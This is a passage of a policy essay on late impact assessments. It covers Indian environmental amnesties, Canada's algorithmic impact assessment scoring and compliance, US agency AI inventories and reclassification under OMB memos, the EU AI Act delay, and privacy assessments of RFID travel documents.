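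Indian developers had reason to think demolition was unlikely. In a 2017 mining case and a 2020 case about pharmaceutical plants, the Supreme Court condemned late clearance in strong terms but let the businesses survive. It later allowed a steel plant to keep running while officials considered its application, citing the jobs that depended on it. The ministry also followed its one-time amnesty of 2017 with an open-ended one in 2021, so a developer could reasonably expect a third.

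Some early starts are not gambles of this kind. Derrybrien's operator had planning permission, and much of the fault lay with the Irish authorities, who had granted it without a proper assessment. The managers of some public projects in India had no profits to gain from opening early, though they may have faced political pressure to do so. Stricter penalties will do little when developers do not know that they need an assessment, or when officials have told them they can go ahead.

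An amnesty can also do some good. The Indian court upheld the 2017 scheme partly because it made violators repair damage and brought them under regulation, which they might otherwise have continued to avoid. The scheme covered only projects already in breach on the day it was announced, so it could not reward anyone who started building afterwards. But it could still have encouraged violations by developers who expected another amnesty, and a government that has granted one will struggle to convince them that it won't grant more.

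### When is demolition worth it?

Demolition makes the threat credible, but it can be very wasteful. Its benefits also depend on the type of harm. Closing a factory that pollutes a river stops the pollution. Taking down the turbines at Derrybrien will not put back the peat or undo the landslide, and it costs Ireland a source of low-carbon electricity. (A refusal may still prevent further harm from the site, and it shows other developers that they can lose their investment.)

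Developers' main argument is that money already spent would be wasted. This is true, but the argument gets stronger the faster they build. A company that has finished building when officials arrive has a much stronger case for leniency than one that has only poured the foundations. If courts accept the argument without requiring anything in return, they reward the developers who did most to avoid the assessment. US judges faced a similar problem with the Dakota Access pipeline, which kept operating while the government wrote its environmental impact statement.

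A court can instead leave the works standing and take away the profit from starting early. In the 2017 mining case, the Indian court made the companies pay the full value of the minerals they had extracted illegally and suspended operations until they obtained clearance. In the pharmaceutical case, the court charged each plant a flat 100 million rupees, which could be more or less than the plant had gained. Taking the full value is a better deterrent, because a company that expects to lose everything it earns before approval has little reason to start early. But this is harder to apply to a hospital or a road, because opening one early produces no obvious profit to confiscate.

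Ordering a developer to stop at the foundations wastes far less than ordering demolition later. But this only works if someone checks for an approved assessment when work begins, and at Derrybrien the authorities themselves had given permission without one.

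## Do governments assess algorithms before using them?

Canada and the United States both require federal bodies to assess certain algorithms before using them, but neither country's public records show how often those bodies do so. Canadian departments published some of their early assessments after the systems had gone live, and the government had disciplined nobody by the time its own staff reported this. In the United States, more than 85 per cent of the high-impact AI that agencies had deployed by 2025 lacked some required information about safeguards. A similar European Union duty for public bodies will probably not apply until December 2027.

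### How Canada scores a system

The AIA's 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points. Questions about the data account for 55 points, and questions about the effects on people and the environment account for 52. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department will reduce the risks, for example by checking the data for bias or giving people a way to appeal. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scoring rules, a department that earns at least 80 per cent of these mitigation points deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

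Suppose a department plans to use software that recommends which benefit claims to refuse. The department's answers add up to 95 risk points, or 56 per cent, which puts the system at level III. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from the risk points, which leaves about 81, or 48 per cent, and lowers the system to level II. With 61 mitigation points, the system would stay at level III.

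The level determines what else the department must do. The table gives the main requirements in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person decides | A person decides |
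| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with checks |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The experts may come from another public body, a university, a research organisation or a contractor. A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At level II and above, the department must also tell people it is using automation and give reasons to anyone it refuses.

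In the example, the 62nd mitigation point removes several requirements, including a final decision by a person, training courses for staff and the deputy head's approval. The deduction gives departments a reason to plan good safeguards. But the project's own leaders complete the questionnaire, and a team in a hurry has an incentive to overstate its safeguards. An outside expert might notice if it did. The 2023 directive called for experts to review the system, and in its November 2024 draft the Government of Canada proposed that they review the AIA as well.

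### Published AIAs

Departments had published only five AIAs by the directive's third review in 2022. The count comes from *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, policy staff at the Secretariat, which oversees the directive. They gave several possible reasons for the low number. The directive covered only systems that departments had developed or procured since April 2020, and the pandemic had diverted staff and money. Many departments might also have been unaware of the directive or unsure which systems it covered. If so, some systems may have gone live without an AIA.

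A government briefing for 2019–20 counted more than 300 federal AI projects. The count included projects at every stage of development and was not limited to those that affected decisions about people, so five out of 300 is not a valid estimate of the share of systems that departments had assessed.

Departments have published at least seven more AIAs on the Government of Canada's Open Government Portal since October 2022. Two of these cover a border reporting app and the processing of visitor records. The portal also has AIAs for refugee sponsorship applications, a hiring pilot, and Veterans Affairs' disability and mental health benefits.

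The portal's listings show when a department released each AIA, but not when the system went live. The wording sometimes provides a clue. In February 2024 the Secretariat released its own AIA for Knockri, a staffing tool, and described the pilot as "proposed", so it probably wrote the document before the pilot began. The Government of Canada's listing for face recognition in the passport programme, released on 20 August 2025, describes the programme as already using the technology. That AIA may have come after launch, but if the programme adopted face recognition before April 2020, it would have needed an AIA only after a significant change to the system.

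### Why most AI systems need no AIA

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of federal AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 departments and agencies. Most of these systems need no AIA. Under the Government of Canada's guide to the directive's scope, a system needs one only if it meets five conditions:

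- An institution bound by the directive uses it. There are about 97 of these. The Canada Revenue Agency, whose fraud-detection tool appears in the register, is not one of them.
- The institution developed, procured or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020.
- It contributes to an administrative decision, which is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgement. Software that only checks whether an applicant is over 18, as a regulation requires, does not.
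- It is in production.

The last condition alone excludes more than half of the register. Das and colleagues found that 39 per cent of the systems, about 160, were in production and 44 per cent were still in development. Many entries are chatbots, translation tools or programs for searching legal databases, which usually play no part in decisions about individuals.

About 86 per cent of the systems are for use by government employees, but internal use does not exempt a system from an AIA. A program that summarises a client's file for an officer deciding on eligibility needs one, though a program that summarises a news article for colleagues does not. Several systems in the register look more like the first program. One, at the border agency, searches across databases to flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information. Another highlights details for officers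 who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Either could still be exempt, for example if it dates from before April 2020.

The assessment requirement has covered decisions about the government's own staff since 2023. Bitar and colleagues recommended the change after press reports that automated tools had helped to shortlist candidates for senior posts, and they cited New York City's law on hiring software as a precedent.

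Das and colleagues noticed few completed AIAs among the register's 409 entries and inferred a gap between the directive and practice, but they did not count the systems that lacked a required AIA. They also cite a study that found public assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated government tools, or about 12. Neither total can serve as the denominator for a compliance rate, because both include tools that need no AIA. To calculate that rate, a researcher would have to check each of the roughly 160 systems in production against the five conditions, and the register's short descriptions would often be too vague to show whether a system meets them.

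The register also has gaps. It does not name Chinook, software that the immigration department has used to process visa, study permit and work permit applications, although the department may have listed it under another name. The government built the register partly from AIAs, according to a description reproduced by the OECD, so systems with an AIA were more likely to be included than systems without one. Even a careful count based on the register would therefore probably overstate compliance.

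### Late publication in Canada

Bitar and colleagues found that departments had released some algorithmic impact assessments only after the systems were in production. Canada's 2021 directive set no deadline for publication, and the Treasury Board Secretariat had only encouraged departments to publish before launch.

A late publication date doesn't prove the assessment was late. A department might have finished its AIA on time and then taken months to translate it and prepare it for the portal. But when the system began to influence decisions, the people affected could not read the AIA, and nobody outside the government could check whether it existed.

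The Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive by the time of the review. In principle, it could use measures ranging from training and persuasion to, in severe cases, financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. It had no grounds to punish a department for publishing an AIA late, because that broke no rule. Never doing an AIA did break a rule, but the Secretariat could act only if it learned of the system.

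The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (April 2023) closed the gap in the wording by requiring departments to publish both the AIA and the findings of any expert review before launch. New systems had until 25 October 2023 to comply. Existing systems had until April 2024 to meet several of the other new requirements, such as bias testing and better explanations of decisions.

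The next review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), concentrated on compliance. Officials proposed that departments be required to send the Secretariat compliance reports before launch, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary of them. An updated directive followed in June 2025, according to government slides hosted by NAPPO, a plant-health organisation. Under the current AIA instructions, which cite a reporting clause numbered 6.5.2, departments are to approve their updates. Both the approval and the clause were in the proposals but not in the 2023 text, so the government seems to have adopted them in some form.

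These reports would give the Secretariat information it lacked in 2022. It could compare the systems in the reports with the AIAs on the portal and ask about any missing AIAs. But a department that does not realise the directive applies to its system will probably not send a report either. The yearly summary would be more useful if it gave each system's launch date next to the date of its AIA.

Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line with the updated directive, according to *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a paper from a company that sells compliance services. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector* gives the same deadline. It applies to systems developed or procured before 24 June 2025, so many of them were already running. For those systems, an AIA completed to meet the deadline comes after deployment. It can still lead a department to add safeguards,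 but the department has already chosen the design and the supplier. It is not clear how many older systems met the deadline.

A department that cannot comply with a requirement can ask for an exception. The responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must approve the request before it goes to a government-wide review board, which is outside the department.

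### What US agencies must do

The US government has changed its rules for AI more often. In March 2024 OMB issued memo M-24-10, which required safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with memo M-25-21, which uses a single category, high-impact AI.

Under M-25-21, an agency must complete an AI impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact system. It must also test the system beforehand, monitor it in use and give people a way to appeal. For each system already in use, the agency had until 3 April 2026 to add these safeguards, stop using the system or obtain a waiver. The agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver to excuse a system from a particular requirement.

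As in Canada, the deadline for existing systems allowed retrospective assessments. An agency that had used a system since 2023 could comply by finishing its assessment in March 2026. An auditor who checked only whether agencies met the deadline would count that system as compliant, although the agency had used it on people for about three years without an assessment.

An agency with a waiver can comply with the memo without doing the assessment, so an auditor should record waivers separately. The chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to keep the system. That officer probably understands the system better than an outsider would, but has less reason to refuse a waiver.

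### Not done or not stated?

US agencies' published inventories of their AI are the main public evidence on compliance. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, analysed the inventories for 2023 to 2025. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI and classed 445 as high-impact. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

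The 85 per cent includes every use for which the agency left out any of the required information, which covers testing, monitoring and appeals as well as impact assessments. Some of these uses may therefore have had a finished impact assessment, for example if the agency left only the question about appeals blank. An agency can also answer every question and state openly that its assessment is unfinished, so a complete entry can describe a system that breaks the rule.

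To measure timing, a researcher would have to look at the answers about the impact assessment alone and sort them roughly as follows.

| What the agency reports about a deployed system | What a researcher can conclude |
|---|---|
| Assessment completed before launch | On time |
| Assessment completed after launch | Retrospective |
| Assessment completed, no date given | It exists, but may have been late |
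| Assessment unfinished or not started | Already late |
| Requirement waived | Excused, not assessed |
| No answer | Nothing about the assessment |

The last row is the hardest to interpret because a blank may mean that the agency did nothing, or that the office filling in the inventory did not know what another office had done. Brookings notes that agencies compile the inventories themselves and that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. Counting every blank as a missing assessment would overstate the failures, but an agency with a finished assessment has every reason to mention it, so leaving out the blanks would probably understate them.

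Leaving the fields blank is still a failure, because OMB explicitly required the information and an agency that had done its assessments properly could have filled in the form in an afternoon. Without that information, the public cannot tell whether an agency has assessed software that may help decide a benefit claim or an arrest.

The inventories also omit uses that agencies cannot disclose and AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme.

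### Changing the label

An agency can also avoid the assessment by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The Biden administration required safeguards for AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. The Trump administration's definition is harder to meet because the AI's output must be a "principal basis" for the outcome. For example, a program might rank tips about possible crimes for an officer, who reads them before deciding whom to investigate. The program surely influences the investigation, but the agency can argue that the officer's own reading is the principal basis.

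Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. The downgraded uses included machine learning that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. Agencies downgraded more than half of the 32 on the grounds that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the high-impact label, including some in medical diagnosis and health care billing.

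Agencies kept the label in about 85 per cent of the matched cases, which is some evidence against a widespread effort to avoid the rules. But the matched cases cover only 207 of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024. The other 144 may have ended, changed name or merged with other entries. If agencies were more likely to rename or drop the systems they had reclassified, the count of 32 reclassified systems is too low. Agencies could settle this by giving every system a permanent number. Some already do, but OMB left the numbers out of the combined lists it published for 2023 and 2024.

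High-impact uses also fell as a share of the inventory, from 16.5 per cent in 2024 under the old definition to 12.3 per cent in 2025 under the new one. At the 2024 share, the 2025 inventory would have contained nearly 600 high-impact uses instead of 445. The narrower definition may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that many of the newly listed uses were for routine office work, which would have needed no assessment under either definition.

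Reclassification can be legitimate. An agency may have been too cautious in 2024, or may have changed a system so that staff rely on it less. Observing how staff use the system would help show whether the new classification is accurate. If officers follow a program's ranking in nearly every case, its output is the main basis for their decisions in practice, even if the agency reported otherwise on its form.

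### The April 2026 deadline

The Brookings report appeared 12 days after the deadline of 3 April 2026, but its figures come from the 2025 inventories. They show how much work agencies still had to do at that point, so they can't be used to tell how many met the deadline.

An agency with an unassessed system had four main options apart from a waiver: finish the work, withdraw the system, reclassify it or miss the deadline. The best-documented examples come from DHS, which missed the deadline with Mobile Fortify and later moved ICE's licence-plate reader back to "pilot" status. The entries DHS filled in that July show that it had reported a safeguard by then, but not when it put the safeguard in place.

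Neither example involves an agency withdrawing a tool, which would be the clearest sign that the deadline was binding but also the most disruptive response. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 166 AI uses in health and medical services in 2025. If doctors there depend on a tool that spots disease in scans, switching it off because of an unfinished document could harm patients. Waivers are meant for cases like that. An agency that scans people's faces in the street can similarly argue that switching off its tool would disrupt its operations, but the people at risk from an error are not the ones who benefit from the tool.

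It is unclear how common each response was across the government. The best evidence would come from comparing each agency's inventory before and after the deadline, system by system. A researcher would need to record relabeled systems as well as new assessments, because an agency can reach full compliance by removing systems from its high-impact list.

### Duties that have not started

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, banks that use AI to score borrowers, and insurers that use it to price life or health cover. The assessment describes how the organisation will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they could suffer and what the organisation will do if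 things go wrong. If a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already covers some of this, the organisation only has to add the rest.

The organisation must also notify a regulator of the results. This could correct a weakness of the DPIA, which regulators seldom see before launch. A regulator that receives every assessment can check them against the systems it knows about to look for missing assessments. But the organisation does not need the regulator's approval, so it can send a poor assessment and launch anyway.

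Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that June EU lawmakers agreed to postpone many of the duties for high-risk AI. Before the amendments were final, the law firm Morgan Lewis advised businesses in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) to treat them as extra time to comply, not as a real loosening of the rules. Etemad gives December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk duties. Article 27 is one of these, so it should start then.

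Until then, a European city can start using a high-risk system without assessing its effects on fundamental rights. It would still need a DPIA for most police or welfare systems. A DPIA examines much of the same material, so the delay may make little practical difference for a city that does one well. The delay matters more for regulators, who must wait at least another 16 months for the notifications.

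The Canadian province of Ontario has had delays as well. Its legislature passed a law on AI in the public sector in November 2024, and the first regulations took effect on 1 July 2026, but the law's AI provisions still had no regulations that month. A federal bill to regulate AI in private companies died in January 2025, and the government confirmed in June 2026 that it would not introduce a successor. The federal directive therefore still applies only to federal departments, and a Canadian bank or employer can use the same software without completing an AIA.

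## Why do assessments arrive late?

Organisations that launch before assessing often gain more than they can expect to lose, and a simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. But many assessments are late without anyone weighing the gains and losses. The people who should do them may not know the system exists, may believe it is exempt, or may have too many other assessments to finish first. Skilled staff with authority inside the organisation seem to make assessments better, but it is less clear that they make them earlier.

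### The price of waiting

This model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A developer has a product ready to launch but has not assessed it. If it cares only about money, it waits for the assessment only if

*p*(*F* + *qS*) > *vw*

The left side is the expected cost of launching early, where *p* is the chance that a regulator finds out, *F* is the fine, *q* is the chance that the regulator then issues a stop order, and *S* is the cost of stopping. The right side is the cost of waiting, which is the value of a week on the market (*v*) times the weeks of delay (*w*).

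If launching is worth €200,000 a week and the assessment takes eight weeks, waiting costs the developer €1.6 million. If the fine is €500,000, the chance of detection is 5 per cent, and the regulator never issues stop orders, the expected penalty is €25,000, so the developer launches before the assessment is finished. At that rate of detection, the fine would have to exceed €32 million to change the decision. Even if detection were certain, the developer would still launch early, because the €500,000 fine is less than a third of the cost of waiting.

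Stop orders add little to a developer's expected loss when detection is rare. If the regulator halted every developer it caught until the eight-week assessment was complete, *S* would be €1.6 million, but that loss would still be only 5 per cent of €2.1 million, or €105,000.

A gate raises both *p* and *q*. If an official must see the assessment before the product can operate, the official discovers every missing assessment and stops every unassessed product. Trying to launch early then has an expected cost of €2.1 million, against €1.6 million for waiting, so the developer waits. This works only if the official is willing to refuse. If half the unassessed products get through, *q* falls to 0.5 and the expected cost of trying to launch early drops to €1.3 million, which is again cheaper than waiting.

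The developer can also reduce *w* by starting the assessment earlier. If it starts eight weeks before the planned launch, while its engineers are still building, there is no delay and the right side falls to zero. Even a €25,000 expected penalty is then a reason to comply, leaving aside the cost of the assessment itself. Much of what developers call the cost of assessment comes from starting it late.

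The formula fits companies better than public bodies. A US agency that skips a PIA pays no fine, and it values an early launch because it helps the agency's mission. With almost no penalty to outweigh, even a small operational benefit is enough to favor launching before the assessment is done.

### The same finding before and after launch

An accurate assessment can be useless if it arrives late. Suppose a product has a feature that will do harm worth 60. Removing it costs 10 before anyone builds the product and 70 after launch, when engineers must rebuild the system and move its users. An assessor would report the same problem at either date. The feature is worth removing before building, but after launch removal costs more than the harm it would prevent. The feature therefore stays, and society is 50 worse off than if it had been removed before building.

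With these redesign costs, timing changes the decision for any harm between 10 and 70. If the harm is greater than 70, the developer should redesign even after launch, but it pays 60 more than it would have before launch. This assumes that the developer treats harm to other people as its own loss. If it would bear only 5 of the 60 in harm, it has no financial reason to redesign at either date, and an early assessment will help only if someone else can use the finding to make the developer redesign.

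In 2007, GAO found that DHS had developed a data-mining tool called ADVISE without assessing the privacy risks. It warned that adding controls later could require "costly and potentially duplicative retrofitting", according to Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008). A 1969 House of Representatives report, quoted in *NEPA Processes for National Environmental Policy* (2010), identified another obstacle to changing course. It warned that "internal momentum" in the lower ranks of an agency could remove alternatives before its leaders made their choice.

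### Causes that a larger fine does not reach

Raising *F* does nothing when a team has never heard of the duty to assess, because the team is not weighing a fine against a delay. A privacy office cannot remind the team if it does not know about the system, which was at least sometimes the case at 13 of the 24 agencies GAO surveyed.

Developers also usually decide, at least at first, whether the duty applies to them, as US agencies did when they removed 32 AI uses from the category that needs safeguards. This discretion can reduce harm. Eric Biber, in Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025), cites the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen's observation that agencies make some projects less environmentally damaging to avoid a full EIS, so the public gets a shorter study but a better project. Biber adds that agencies may also drop useful work, such as managing forests to reduce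 fire risk, because it would require an EIS.

Staff shortages make waiting more expensive, which gives teams a stronger reason to bypass the assessment office. If the developer in the model has to queue 12 weeks for an assessor, *w* rises from eight weeks to 20 and the cost of waiting rises to €4 million.

Systems also change after their assessments. A company that releases a new version every four weeks cannot finish an eight-week assessment of each one before release. It can assess a range of likely changes in advance, or reassess only when a change affects the risks, but then someone, usually the developer, has to decide which changes matter.

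Outside experts might catch what the developer missed, but they tend to see the plans late. The E-Government Act gives the public no role while an agency is writing a privacy impact assessment. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that the proposal is already well developed by the time outsiders can comment, so comments are more likely to lead to small revisions than to a different technology.

### Two departments and one technology

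In the early 2000s, the State Department and DHS both planned to put radio frequency identification (RFID) chips, which can be read without contact, in travel documents. Bamberger and Mulligan compared what the two departments did. Both had to follow the same statute and OMB guidance, and neither faced much outside supervision of its privacy impact assessments (PIAs).

The State Department's privacy impact assessment (PIA) for putting radio (RFID) chips in US passports was a page and a half long and mentioned neither RFID nor any privacy risk from the chips. Yet staff had been discussing "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the holder's knowledge, since at least January 2003. The department did not order tests for skimming until February 2005, several months after the PIA. In its proposed rule that month, it rejected encryption because the chip held only what was already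 printed in the passport. After criticism, it added shielding to the cover, a code that locks the chip, and encryption, and the launch slipped by a year. It never examined whether a radio chip was the right technology.

DHS wanted to record when foreign visitors left the country by land, as part of its US-VISIT programme. Visitors would carry a form with an embedded chip that held only a reference number. The two PIAs ran to more than 40 pages and set out how data would move through the system, what could go wrong and how DHS would respond. DHS's chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, met privacy and immigration groups, and the department addressed some of their concerns in the design. DHS did all this even though OMB made PIAs optional for foreigners' data.

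Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference partly to Kelly's standing. Congress had created her post, and she reported directly to the secretary. Her counterpart at State was an assistant secretary with many other duties. Kelly also hired experienced privacy specialists and placed some in the operating units, including US-VISIT.

They also credit an outside advisory committee of privacy and security experts, but the dates fit this explanation less well. DHS announced the committee's members in February 2005, and both PIAs date from 2004. According to RFID Journal's *DHS Privacy Committee Finalizes Report on RFID IDs*, the committee's report on RFID came too late to influence the passports because the government was already putting chips in them.

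The comparison is decent evidence that expertise and internal standing improve an assessment, but not that they make it arrive on time. In December 2003 Senator Joe Lieberman, who wrote the E-Government Act, complained that DHS had failed to conduct and publish PIAs for US-VISIT's biometric technology. In fiscal year 2006, DHS reported that 76 per cent of its systems that needed a PIA had no complete or current one. State reported PIAs for 151 per cent of its systems, an impossible figure that Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to a difference in terminology. A strong privacy office can evidently produce a thorough PIA for a prominent programme while most of the department's other systems lack a complete or current one.

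With only two cases, it is also hard to separate Kelly's influence from that of DHS being a new department with few settled habits. The arrangement did not last. After she resigned, the post was vacant for ten months, and a new secretary moved authority over privacy to a central policy office.

### Specialists inside the agency

Environmental assessment has a longer history, and it may have changed agencies as much through the people they hired as through the documents they wrote. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) studies the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. NEPA required both agencies to analyse effects they had previously neglected, so they needed staff who could do the analysis. Biber summarises how such hiring can change an agency. If a dam-building agency run by civil engineers has to study fish, it must hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about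 fish and will bring that view into internal decisions. They can object while the engineers are still choosing a site, long before the EIS is due.

New staff do not automatically have influence. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, Taylor found that an environmental unit's effectiveness depended on its commitment, its autonomy, support from outside the agency and clear goals. Many agencies resisted NEPA at first, and their employees attribute the later change largely to pressure from the courts and the White House. CEQ concluded in its 25-year review that NEPA had made agencies take a hard look at environmental consequences, although CEQ was judging a law it oversaw.

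Analysts' independence can make assessments late. Shapiro (2017), in *Structure and Process*, interviewed 32 people who worked on cost-benefit analyses or environmental assessments. More independent analysts could more easily challenge the option their agency preferred, but their colleagues brought them into the decision later. The analysts still preferred independence. An organisation could get some early involvement and some independence by placing a specialist with the designers from the start and having a separate office review the result, which is roughly what Kelly did at DHS.

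### When companies assess themselves

A company usually knows far more about its software than any regulator does, so a law on algorithmic impact assessments has to rely on the company to do much of the work. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, identifies two purposes for such a law. The first is to make developers think about harms early, when they are easier to fix. He compares putting this off to technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that get a product working quickly but take more effort to undo later. The second is to create a record of what developers chose and why, which regulators can learn from.

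Selbst expects the first purpose, improving design, to fail in many companies, because managers want to make money and a frank account of a product's dangers could help someone sue. A penalty for having no AIA does not guarantee a good one, and it can lead a company to treat the AIA as a form to fill in. He argues that AIAs will improve design only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". The second purpose, informing later rules, is easier to achieve because even incomplete records from many companies can help. But companies have to write these records as they make design choices, since it is very hard to reconstruct afterwards how hundreds of small choices combined to cause an error.

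If Selbst is right, a gate can make a company finish its AIA before launch without making anyone consider the findings. He is predicting this from organisational theory, however, and he allows that responsible companies may gradually raise standards across the industry. DHS also gives some reason for hope, because its privacy staff influenced a design even though the department's main mission was security. But Kelly had the support of the department's secretary and did not have to answer to investors.

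### What only use can reveal

Some critics doubt that early assessments deserve so much weight, because certain facts emerge only when people use a system. Karkkainen, in *Toward a smarter NEPA* (2002), argues that predictions are inevitably inexact and open to dispute. Agencies that fear lawsuits respond with long, costly documents that contain little useful information. Software assessors face the same difficulty. According to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, they can draw on design records, tests and earlier uses of similar systems before deployment, but they can study the system's actual effects only afterwards.

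An early forecast can be wrong. The federal agency responsible for offshore drilling completed an EIS before the lease sale that included the site where the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. The agency expected one or two spills, most likely of 4,600 barrels each, and thought that oil from deep water would disperse before reaching the shore. The blowout released millions of barrels, and some of the oil reached the shore. But the agency had acknowledged in the same EIS that blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, often failed. It could have studied a much larger spill with the information it had.

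When a developer can answer a question only by having people use the product, it can start with a small pilot. In the earlier example, a feature does harm worth 60. If nobody can detect that harm until people use the product, a pilot with 5 per cent of the users does harm worth 3. If redesign at that stage costs 25, it avoids the remaining 57, and the total cost is 28 instead of 60. The developer still needs an assessment before the pilot to protect the people in it and to decide what to measure and which results would end the project.

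DHS tested its RFID forms at five border crossings, found them unreliable, and announced in February 2007 that it was abandoning the plan. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIAs, together with scrutiny from Congress, the public and the advisory committee, contributed greatly to that decision. GAO had also pointed out that the technology could not confirm that the person leaving was the person who had entered. DHS could have foreseen this flaw without a field test, because a visitor could hand the form to someone else.

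A pilot is a good answer to Karkkainen's objection only if the developer is still free to stop. If the developer has already signed a national contract, the cost of redesign may be close to 70 again. A pilot also needs a fixed size and end date, or an agency can avoid safeguards by calling a system in normal use a pilot. Small pilots also miss rare harms. If a product seriously injures one user in 100,000, a pilot with 1,000 users has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing a case.

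## Can money and operating permission be withheld until the assessment is done?

Funders and approvers can hold a project back until someone has assessed it. The US Congress did this with Secure Flight, a system for checking airline passengers against terrorist watch lists, which began operating in January 2009, almost three and a half years later than planned. Most such conditions are weaker. For example, the White House budget office (OMB) started collecting privacy impact assessments with agencies' funding requests in 2003, but three years later about one in six of the federal systems that needed an assessment didn't have a complete or current one.

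### What a gate needs

The person who controls the money or the permission must be willing to refuse and must ask for useful evidence. If an agency requests $10 million for a database and a budget official checks only that the request includes a PIA, the agency can send a page and a half, which is all the State Department wrote about its passport chips. To judge the PIA, the official needs time to read it and enough technical knowledge to notice what it leaves out.

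That knowledge is hard to get, according to Bamberger and Mulligan. Agencies can present the choice of a system as purely technical, even when it determines how much they can learn about people. The privacy risks often depend on how an agency has set up its system, so an outsider may have to test that system to find them. Refusal can also be politically dangerous, because an official who blocks a security programme on privacy grounds may be blamed for the next attack.

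Agencies request funding about a year before they can spend it, so an assessment required at that stage tends to be thin. They don't request permission to operate until they have paid for most of the system, and an assessment required then tends to be thorough but change little.

Project teams can also avoid these controls without breaking any rule. They may be able to use money they already have, describe the system as a test, or find a new use for something already approved. Federal environmental permits have a similar weakness, because a pipeline company can build on private land while it waits for permission to cross a river.

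### The budget office

In August 2003 an OMB official announced that agencies would have to submit privacy assessments of their major IT systems with their business cases, which justify each investment. Route Fifty, a government news outlet, reported in *For fiscal 2005, agencies will assess privacy of systems* (2003) that this was the first such requirement. Bolten set out the procedure in the September memo on the E-Government Act. For each covered system that needed money in fiscal year 2005, the agency had to email the PIA to OMB with the investment's identification number by 3 October 2003. The memo is dated 26 September, so agencies that had not acted on OMB's earlier messages had one week to do this.

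OMB received more than 300 PIAs for major systems, and many agencies sent extra ones for smaller systems. Eva Kleederman, an OMB privacy analyst, said "we were inundated with PIAs" and called their quality good, according to Route Fifty's *OMB* (2004). She spoke about four months after the deadline, so to have read them all by then, OMB staff would have had to read about 17 a week while also preparing the rest of the budget. They could probably check that each PIA covered the required topics, but they would have struggled to test many of the agencies' claims.

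In Route Fifty's *Serious about privacy* (2004), a privacy specialist named Schwartz said that some projects had arrived without PIAs and that OMB had returned their business cases so that the agencies could complete them. Other projects, including US-VISIT, went through several versions of their PIAs. OMB may therefore deserve some of the credit that Bamberger and Mulligan gave the DHS privacy officer for US-VISIT's long PIAs.

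Returning a business case delays a project, whereas refusing the money could end it. It is not clear that OMB ever refused money because of a missing PIA. Privacy may also have counted for little in its decisions. *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume of the president's budget, lists criteria for scoring business cases, including expected benefits, the chance of success, management and cyber-security, but not privacy. The list is not exhaustive, so OMB may have considered privacy too, but an agency reading it would have concluded that security mattered more.

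By fiscal year 2006, after three rounds of budget requests under the new rule, four agencies still lacked a complete or current PIA for at least half of their covered systems. The figures agencies reported to OMB, which Bamberger and Mulligan collected, put the share at 76 per cent at DHS, 63 per cent at the Department of Defense, 52 per cent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and 50 per cent at the Environmental Protection Agency. The government-wide share was 16 per cent, but several agencies reported PIAs for more than 100 per cent of their systems, so the true share was probably higher.

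These figures do not prove that OMB funded projects it should have stopped. They include smaller systems, while OMB required PIAs only with funding requests for major ones, and some of the PIAs had merely gone out of date. Still, a funding review that covers only major investments gives agencies no reason to finish a PIA for a small database, which can hold very sensitive information.

Canada also links PIAs to departments' submissions to the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that approves spending. This link has the same limit, because it covers only projects that need a submission. A police force or fisheries department that buys a phone-extraction tool from its existing budget probably doesn't need to make a submission. This may partly explain how 13 Canadian bodies could acquire such tools without doing the PIAs.

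### Eight conditions for CAPPS II

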